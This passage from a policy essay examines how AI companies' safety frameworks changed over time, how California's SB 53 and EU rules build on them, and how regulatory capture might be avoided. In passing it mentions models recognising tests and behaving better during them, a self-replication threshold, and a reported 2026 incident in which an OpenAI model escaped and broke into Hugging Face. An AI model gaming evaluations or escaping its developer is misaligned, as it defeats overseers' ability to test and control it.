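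Rost concentrates on verification and penalties. The study rates six arrangements for governing AI, or proposed as models for it, on six criteria from political theory. Voluntary company commitments failed on four:

- legitimacy, because no democratic body authorised them;
- accountability, because nobody outside can demand an explanation or impose consequences;
- non-domination, because the people affected cannot contest a company's decisions;
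- resilience, because nothing takes over if a company's internal system breaks down.

The US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI did far better, failing none of the criteria and showing strain on only one.

Rost calls the underlying problem "self-referential opacity", meaning that the company being governed also writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results. Requiring more disclosure does not solve this, because the company controls the disclosure too. Rost distinguishes this from regulatory capture because a purely voluntary framework has no outside regulator for the industry to control.

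One person developed the criteria and assigned all the ratings. Rost also acknowledges that the voluntary commitments may have scored badly because they are voluntary. A low score for legitimacy is almost guaranteed, since a private company's policy can hardly have a democratic mandate. The ratings are therefore more useful for identifying what a law would need to add than for judging how well any company behaves.

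### How companies have changed their commitments

If companies weaken their commitments when keeping them becomes expensive, a law based on those commitments will be weak as well. The table gives the main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Subject | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: releasing a model | Only if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower (2023) | If safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk (2025) |
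| Anthropic: a model too dangerous for its safeguards | Do not train or deploy it (2023 to 2025) | A promise to delay in two situations only, both of which depend on competitors (2026) |
| Anthropic: money for a pause | Plan finances so that the company can afford one (2023) | Gone by March 2025 |
| Anthropic: a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Show that the risk from its pursuing the wrong goals is acceptable (2025) | No such threshold (2026) |
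| Anthropic: protecting weights from theft by governments | Required once a model dramatically speeds up AI research (2025) | Recommended for the whole industry (2026) |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI previously refused to release any model above "medium risk". Under the new terms, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. Fortune's account makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a very capable model if its safeguards brought the rating down.

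OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for using the clause on rivals, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. One condition is that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to weaken their protections until they were only slightly stronger than its own.

OpenAI also gave up a fixed standard. The 2023 framework described what "medium" meant, whereas under the new one the company's leaders decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the new structure more sensible than the old one, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

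Anthropic's change went further. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. According to GovAI, the policy already had an exception in 2023 for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later Anthropic widened the exception. If a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to act.

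Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. Neither situation arises in an ordinary race, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without a policy.

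Anthropic gave several reasons besides the ambiguity of its thresholds. It argued that if it stopped alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research while careless rivals set the pace. It also said that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

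GovAI reports another argument for the change: crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed one. This is probably right, and it is also a strong reason for someone other than Anthropic to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The timing of some changes supports the critics. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had missed its three-month deadline for new tests by three days, and extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter security standard into effect, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that standard covers. By its own account, Anthropic judged on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but found it increasingly difficult to be sure. Two weeks later it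 published a policy without that threshold.

None of this shows bad faith. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before its policy required one. But an outside regulator would at least have asked why a limit changed just as a model approached it.

Reactions to the 2026 rewrite were harsh at first. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety promises worthless. GovAI's analysts worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and regretted losing the signal that a real pause would have sent. They became more positive after studying the text, partly because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and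 partly because they had never thought it likely to pause. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour.

The frameworks sometimes changed what companies did. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI restricted its work on Astra when it suspected that the model had reached a critical threshold. These steps were burdensome, and no law had required them in that form. They are evidence against the claim that frameworks are only for show, but not against the claim that companies relax them when they become too burdensome.

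### When the law enforces a plan the company can rewrite

SB 53 lets a company change its plan instead of breaking it. If the promise to pause that Anthropic removed in its rewrite had been in the framework the law requires it to publish, the company would only have had to publish and explain the new text. It did both voluntarily, so the law would have made no difference.

Enforcement may also give companies a reason to promise less. A company that makes a precise commitment, such as testing a model every three months, risks a penalty each time a test is due. Its lawyers would normally prefer a vague commitment, which carries almost no such risk, so a law meant to strengthen the frameworks could gradually make them vaguer.

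Companies can keep their legal duties and their more ambitious promises in separate documents, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under Californian law, aims to meet "baseline legal requirements". The state's penalties for breaking a framework may therefore not apply to the promises that matter most, unless the company repeats them in the legal document.

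Rost suggests borrowing a remedy from medical device regulation. A manufacturer can agree with the Food and Drug Administration in advance on which changes it may make to a product after approval, and any change outside those limits needs a new review. A similar rule for safety frameworks might let a developer replace a test with a harder one on its own, but require outside approval to delete a threshold or weaken a safeguard.

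This would be a stronger rule that is close to existing practice, which is the kind of evidence premise 4b needs. But companies would ask for generous limits at the start, and California would need an office with the power and staff to judge the requests. Rost adds that such limits could fail if a model learned to recognise a test and behave differently during it. There is also no evidence that companies lobbied against this idea, so its absence from the state laws could be an oversight.

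### What defenders answer

Defenders of the frameworks reply that outsiders can check a published plan, even an imperfect one. The record of Anthropic's retreats comes largely from Anthropic itself, which keeps the old versions of its policy online and marks most of the changes. Nobody can accuse a company without a policy of breaking its word. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and has had to approve the reviewers. But an outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A separate yearly check covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

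The science is also immature, which is a real problem for legislators. In 2023 Anthropic planned to apply stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify those safeguards, and that reaching the threshold would lead to further testing instead. If California had written the 2023 version into law, every large developer might have had to spend money on the wrong danger. This is one company's assessment of its own threshold, but other early thresholds probably contained similar mistakes.

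This is a good argument against putting detailed thresholds in a statute. It does not justify leaving out auditors or stronger penalties, because neither depends on a particular test. When California dropped outside audits from SB 53, the stated reason was opposition, not science. The audits would not have started until 2030, so nobody can yet point to any harm they would have prevented.

Some developers have also begun to ask for binding rules, which companies trying to forestall regulation would be unlikely to do. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must defend the safety of their models and whether their arguments are good enough. OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, and Amodei proposed in November that the federal government be able to block dangerous training. Anthropic had hoped from early on that its policy would inform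 laws. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of that policy, also recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal of such policies in 2023 was to force developers to work urgently on reducing risk.

These statements weaken the claim that the companies intended to prevent regulation. They are weaker evidence about what the frameworks achieved, because a company can want a law in principle and still oppose a specific strict bill. In 2024, for example, Anthropic asked California to drop most enforcement that would apply before harm had occurred. GovAI's analysts think the company should now push harder for regulation, since by its own reasoning only rules that bind every developer can solve the problem that made it drop its commitment to pause.

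### Too weak and too burdensome at once

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often make opposite complaints. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that would crush start-ups, while Yew and Judge think the companies' safety practices help them avoid rules. Both could be right about the same law, depending on how much it burdens newcomers and how much danger it removes.

| | Cheap for newcomers | Expensive for newcomers |
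|---|---|---|
| Removes much of the danger | Neither charge holds | The rule shuts out competitors, but is capture only if the public loses more than it gains |
| Removes little of the danger | The rule is too weak | Both charges hold |

The complaints that a law is too weak and that it is too burdensome contradict each other when they concern the same duty and the same company. A law that only makes developers write down what they already do can hardly ruin them, and it is hard to call the law a formality if it forces them to make expensive changes that reduce the danger. Since SB 53 exempts small companies from its main duties and lets large ones choose their own thresholds, it is much more plausible that the law is too weak than that it keeps start-ups out.

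Both charges can hold when rules demand little of the leading developers but burden everyone else. A law could require every developer, whatever its size, to hire an auditor to certify that it follows industry best practice, defined as whatever the largest companies do. Those companies would only have to pay the auditor, while a newcomer would also have to copy procedures designed for another company's products. If the procedures did little to prevent a catastrophe, the law would reduce competition and barely improve safety.

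The EU's Code of Practice has some of these features, since it has no revenue exemption and defines best practice by what providers themselves accept. But it also requires large companies to do things that several of them resisted. It is more burdensome than California's law and harder to criticize as weak.

Changing who must comply often answers one charge but strengthens the other. When California raised its revenue threshold, for instance, it relieved smaller companies but left more models outside the main rules. Other changes avoid this conflict. Requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to get outside approval before weakening their safety plans would make the law stricter without adding costs for start-ups.

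## The claim that the frameworks give regulators a vocabulary they lacked

Defenders of the frameworks argue that before 2023 officials had no good way to specify in a rule what makes an AI model dangerous, and that the companies supplied one. They therefore see the companies' part in the rules as a service, while people who find the rules too burdensome and people who find them too weak tend to see it as a problem. If the defenders are right, officials may have copied the frameworks because they were useful, which would weaken the claim that company influence explains the rules.

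The defence rests on four claims:

- Regulators had no tested way to describe dangerous capabilities.
- The developers had the models and most of the people who understood them.
- By publishing frameworks, the developers made their terms and methods available to everyone.
- Governments can adopt those terms and methods and still set stricter requirements.

This defence doesn't require the companies to have been unselfish, since a company can publish something useful in the hope of influencing the law. It also doesn't rule out capture. Officials could adopt sensible terms and then let the companies define them too loosely.

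### Two early papers

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, two months before Anthropic published the first framework. They wanted developers to try out safety practices with academics and civil society. Practices that worked could become standards and eventually legal requirements. Self-regulation could therefore help build "the infrastructure necessary for formal regulation", but they did not expect it to be enough. Governments would also need to see what developers were doing and be able to enforce the standards, perhaps by requiring a licence to release or even train the most dangerous models.

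They also saw the risk of capture. A regulator with too few experts might depend on the companies for information, and even a well-staffed one could make established firms more powerful. Their suggested safeguards included consulting many interest groups, relying on independent experts, reassessing the rules regularly, and making former officials wait before joining a company they had regulated.

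Eight of the 24 authors listed a developer or its research arm among their affiliations. Four were at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere's research lab. A ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. According to the paper, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed all of it. Still, people from the companies that would be regulated helped argue for basing regulation on company practice. They did not argue for leaving the companies unregulated, though someone worried about barriers to entry would be suspicious of the licences.

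In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) asked how specific the law should be. A specific rule might prescribe a particular test, while a principle might only require developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles, closely overseeing how companies follow them, and urgently building expertise in government so that the rules could become more specific.

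None of the five authors listed an affiliation with a developer. They worked at GovAI, RAND, the University of Oxford and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. But two of them had also worked on the 2023 paper, so the two papers are not independent sources of support.

Schuett and colleagues concluded that nobody outside the companies could yet write the details of capability thresholds. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies lacked the expertise and the confidential information, and they might not be able to update the requirements fast enough. They argued that regulators should therefore begin by overseeing the companies' own policies, because judging whether a safety policy is adequate is much easier than writing one.

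The oversight they had in mind was demanding. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Regulators would have the power to investigate and to correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent testers and auditors would check the companies' claims. The paper warns regulators about capture because they would have to cooperate closely with the companies.

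In SB 53, California followed Schuett and colleagues' advice to let companies write their own policies, but not their advice to watch the companies closely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Anyone who accepts Schuett and colleagues' reasons for leaving thresholds to the companies should therefore be dissatisfied with SB 53. The EU is closer to what they recommended, since the AI Office receives the companies' frameworks and can now evaluate models itself.

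### Later defences

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company frameworks with international risk management standards. It finds that the standards are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI and change too slowly. It proposes combining the rigour of the standards with the frameworks' knowledge of frontier models. This defence is more modest because it treats the frameworks as an addition to what regulators already had.

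Another defence of the frameworks concerns their if-then form. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Holden Karnofsky's argument that people can agree on what to do if a model becomes dangerous without agreeing on how soon that will happen. Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, also thought voluntary commitments could serve as a prototype for regulation. The if-then form makes regulation easier to support, because a legislator who thinks the danger is decades away can vote for a rule whose most expensive requirements apply only once a model crosses a threshold. It also benefits companies that want to put off those requirements.

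Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments that the public can monitor and the state can enforce, and to collect the evidence needed for later rules.

OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI, which came almost three years after the first framework, suggests that the vocabulary is still far from complete. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review by the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the proposal one of the first comprehensive plans that a frontier developer has put before policymakers. But it finds that the proposal specifies federal pre-emption far more fully than the threshold definitions, the methods of measurement or the institutions that would assess models, and leaves much of that work to policymakers.

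### What the companies knew and what they published

The claim that regulators had no vocabulary is too strong. The defence, aviation and nuclear power industries already used safety cases. The British government's 2023 guidance also recommended defining risk thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

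Companies often fell short of that standard. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's first framework that reasonable observers could interpret differently. British officials had a clearer idea than some of the companies of what a good threshold would look like, but they left it to others to write one.

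Regulators mainly lacked knowledge of what the models could do and how to find out. Schuett and colleagues described testing in 2024 as "more art than science". The best way to draw out a model's full ability can differ between models, and a developer's staff usually know best which techniques work on theirs.

The companies' advantage was smaller on other subjects. National security agencies know a great deal about protecting secrets from foreign governments, and outside experts had already written fairly specific guidelines for securing model weights. Schuett and colleagues also thought regulators could specify straight away what companies should report, which was reasonable because companies often want to keep such information private. Regulators' lack of expertise is therefore a good reason to borrow capability thresholds and tests from companies, but not to let companies decide what to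 report or how large the penalties should be.

Publishing the frameworks spread some common terms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules for frontier AI and finds that they largely agree on how to govern it, by having developers assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and publish their safety plans. They agree less on what to govern. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* adds that many company frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their possible real-world effects. So regulators got a common outline for a safety plan, but not common definitions. An official who knows what OpenAI means by "High" can't assume that another company would put the same model in its equivalent category.

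The EU's Code of Practice shows that governments can adopt the companies' outline and add stricter duties. But the outline doesn't specify thresholds, which makes it easy for governments to let each company set its own, as the EU and California both did.

### What regulators could have used instead

The value of the frameworks to regulators depends on what the alternatives were. The table lists the main ones.

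| Approach | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds | The amount of arithmetic used in training | Dangerous models that needed less of it |
| Lists of high-risk uses | Where people use AI, such as in hiring | Dangers that don't depend on a listed use |
| Liability | Harm that has already happened, and often whether the developer was careful | Dangers that have not yet caused harm, and harm too large for anyone to compensate |
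| Licensing | Whether a developer meets a standard before it acts | Whatever the standard leaves out |
| Public capability thresholds | What a model can do, compared with a limit set by a public body | Dangers that officials have not foreseen |

Computing thresholds are easy to apply, and the EU, California and New York all use them to decide which models or companies to cover. But they don't show whether a model is dangerous, and they go out of date. If algorithms become four times as efficient every year, then after two years developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with one-sixteenth as many, or about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's. Dean Ball adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra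 training after the main run.

Lists of high-risk uses work well for harms that depend on the setting, such as an employer's unfair screening of job applicants. They are less useful when a model makes crime easier everywhere. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law regulates only how AI is used, the police must handle every case while the developer might face no consequences.

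Liability has the advantage of probably needing no new law. Ball objects that very few cases reach trial, so courts give developers little guidance, and that only about half of the compensation reaches victims. Under an American scheme for vaccine injuries, the figure is about 85%. People also tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else was more at fault. A court deciding whether a developer was careful enough would probably also look at what other developers do, and therefore at their frameworks.

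Licensing is common in aviation, banking and medicine. Anderljung and colleagues also point to an American programme that requires people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. Officials in that programme can work from a list of named substances. But an agency that licensed AI models would first have to say which abilities are dangerous, so it would need capability thresholds or something like them.

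Only thresholds written by a public body could fully replace the companies' own. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues thought it was too early for these, but they expected the law to become more specific as safety practices improved and officials learned more. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, some officials presumably had criteria of their own, but have not published them.

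The argument that the frameworks give regulators a vocabulary they lacked was stronger in 2023 than it is now. It explains why governments started with the companies' terms, but it is a weaker reason to let companies set the thresholds indefinitely, because it depends on governments lacking experience that they are supposed to be gaining.

### Harms that don't fit a threshold

Terms that help officials describe some dangers can lead them to neglect others. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that frameworks cover only some of the risks that could do large-scale harm to public safety or national security. The frameworks mostly leave out discrimination, job losses and market power.

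Legislators who started from capability thresholds would struggle to find a place for discrimination, job losses or market power, because a threshold describes something that a single model can do. Discrimination depends on who uses a model and for what. The same model might rank job applicants unfairly for one employer and do no harm at another. Job losses depend on the decisions of thousands of employers. Market power is a feature of an industry, so no test of a model could detect it.

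An AI ethics researcher interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that misleading measures of harm draw attention away from labour markets, economic inequality and democratic control of AI. The companies could benefit from this, because rules on jobs or market power could affect the core of their business, while rules on catastrophic misuse restrict a few dangerous abilities that most customers never need.

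Defenders can reply that one law does not have to cover everything. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier regulation to be part of a broader set of policies, and wrote that the risks of current AI systems needed urgent attention. The EU AI Act deals with hiring and policing in separate chapters, and in 2024 Colorado's governor signed a law to protect consumers in their dealings with AI. Competition law and civil rights law also apply to AI companies. METR notes that the frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields instead of focusing only on catastrophes. But those two companies had no capability thresholds, which supports the point that thresholds don't suit such risks well.

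The reply is convincing as long as the other laws remain in force, but federal pre-emption could override some of them. Congress might adopt a national standard for catastrophic risk and, in the same law, displace state rules on discrimination or consumer protection. A standard written in the companies' terms would then have helped to remove protections against harms those terms never covered. The damage would depend on how broadly Congress wrote the pre-emption clause, so legislators concerned about these harms should watch that clause more closely than the capability thresholds.

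### Borrowing in other industries

American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order from the one Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI. It started with concrete rules written by the government's own experts and later became more principle-based. Officials could write those rules because the government had built the first reactors itself, whereas private companies developed frontier AI. So regulators of a new and dangerous technology don't always have to begin with the industry's terms, but they do need their own experts.

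Those experts may be hard to keep. An executive at an American advocacy group told Wei and colleagues that AI resembled the nuclear industry of the 1950s, because most credible experts either had ties to the industry or would want a job in it after leaving government.

European product safety is closer to the AI case. Since the 1980s, EU laws have set general requirements and relied on technical standards for the details. A law might require a product to be "sufficiently robust", and a standard would specify what that means. Anderljung and colleagues cite this as a precedent for building regulation on privately developed standards, though they do not examine how well it protected consumers. The comparison is weaker for AI because experts still disagree about which safeguards a given AI ability requires, whereas engineers generally agree on how to test a ladder's strength.

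American product liability law shows that officials can adopt private wording that is bad for industry. In the 1960s the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts, published a rule holding sellers liable for harm from defective products even if they had been careful. According to Ball, most states adopted it within a few years. By the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment were struggling to afford or even find insurance, and many states later reformed their laws.

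The rule cost manufacturers too much for anyone to say they had used it to capture the courts. Who wrote the borrowed text therefore matters more than whether the writers were public or private. The problems also took about two decades to become obvious, and AI regulators may not have that long to correct a mistake.

### How to borrow without being captured

Five conditions would help to separate sensible borrowing from capture. The table describes what to look for.

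| Condition | Consistent with borrowing | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Public thresholds | A public body decides how much danger is acceptable, even if it uses a company's terms | Each company decides for itself |
| Independent testing | Testers whom the company does not control check its results | The company tests its own models, or chooses who does |
| Expertise in government | Officials can tell when a company's explanation is wrong | Officials can check only that there is an explanation |
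| Open drafting records | Outsiders can see who asked for each change | Companies make their requests in private |
| Scheduled review | Legislators have to reconsider the borrowed terms by a set date | The first version stays because nobody reopens it |

Officials may leave a decision to companies for good reasons, so a warning sign does not prove capture. But the conditions make capture harder to achieve and easier to detect. Thresholds set by government matter most, because they stop companies from deciding what counts as too dangerous. They do little good without expertise in government, since officials who can't judge a threshold may copy one from a company.

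Independent testing is easy to do badly. Anderljung and colleagues want outside testers to have enough skill, time, money and access to the model, and warn that a shallow test can give false assurance. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's own tests of Llama 3, which checked whether the model would comply with requests for harmful content but did not account for users who cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. The results therefore revealed little about the danger in practice.

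Paskov and colleagues proposed that the EU set up a taskforce of independent researchers to write and update standards for such tests. Good tests would measure what they are supposed to, predict how a model behaves outside the laboratory, give the same result when repeated, and work for different organisations. The proposal would meet several of the conditions, but it covers only how to measure an ability, not how much of it is acceptable.

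Wei and colleagues describe their remedies as preliminary. Most urgently, they recommend building expertise in government and civil society, including by fully funding NIST, the US standards agency. They also suggest watchdogs, independent reviews of proposed rules, stricter limits on officials who leave to join the industry, and independent funding for auditors. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency rules alone would curb industry influence. One thought that requiring officials to disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. Disclosure would at least give researchers better evidence of who caused a change in a bill.

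The remedy that best fits the frameworks is to involve people from outside the industry before anyone drafts a law, because a published company policy is most likely to become the starting point at that stage. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that wider consultation could slow policymaking down, which is a serious drawback when AI advances so quickly. Limits on moving between government and industry can also make it harder for governments to hire people who know how the companies work. Many interviewees saw no good remedy for cultural capture, in which officials sincerely come to share the industry's views.

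### A standard list of capabilities

Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, wants companies to replace their differing thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model that can't tell when people are testing it can't deliberately behave better during tests. If all companies tested for the same abilities, outsiders could compare their results and might get an earlier warning.

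One objection is that AI changes faster than standards do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to develop one, and experts may not agree on which AI abilities lead to disaster. Pistillo's answer is to start with a list of the abilities they agree on. The Frontier Model Forum could seek an early consensus among developers, and official standards bodies could then involve other groups and improve the list.

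This would save time, but it would let the developers write the first draft. Companies already have an advantage in the official standards bodies because they have more resources than other participants, according to people interviewed by Wei and colleagues. These bodies could change the draft, but other groups would be arguing against a text that the whole industry had already accepted.

Pistillo would still let companies decide which abilities on the list pose an unacceptable risk. Regulators would get the common vocabulary that the frameworks failed to provide, but no public thresholds.

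### Ball's private regulators

Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that private organisations regulate frontier developers under government supervision. The scheme would work like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private regulators that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them and agree to meet its safety and security standards.
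3. The regulator audits the developer every year and can withdraw its certificate.
4. While certified, the developer is protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models.
5. The commission audits the regulators and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent.

The protection would not cover developers that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a company's own use of a model. Ball's example of the latter is a model that escapes from its developer and harms outsiders, which is close to what happened when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

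Ball argues that competition among several regulators would keep costs down and encourage better methods, including the use of AI to monitor AI. Private organisations could also adopt new technology faster than a government agency. The scheme would give a public body the final decision on who may regulate, unlike the purely private governance that the R Street Institute favours.

The main danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's safeguard is that when a regulator loses its licence, every developer it certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known for leniency. But if one regulator had certified most of the largest developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose them all to lawsuits at once. Ball intends the penalty for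 serious misconduct, so a regulator that was only somewhat too lenient might never face it.

The private regulators would probably also have to recruit from the companies they oversee, and some of their staff might still own shares in those companies. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the regulators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff they make up. These rules are sensible but would not stop an employee from hoping for a job at a developer later.

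Ball says one reason to prefer private bodies is trust, because companies are more willing to share sensitive information with a neutral organisation than with an aggressive regulator. Ball's example of a body that already receives such information is the Frontier Model Forum, which is the developers' own association and would presumably fail the scheme's requirement of independence. A main inspiration for the proposal was a paper on competing private regulators by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Ball discloses that the scheme would cover that company.

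The scheme would not have the government set thresholds either. The private regulators would write the standards, and the commission would have no broad power to make rules. A developer that disliked one regulator's threshold could switch to another regulator, or leave the scheme and lose its legal protection. This would give developers less freedom than a voluntary framework, but more than a threshold set by law.
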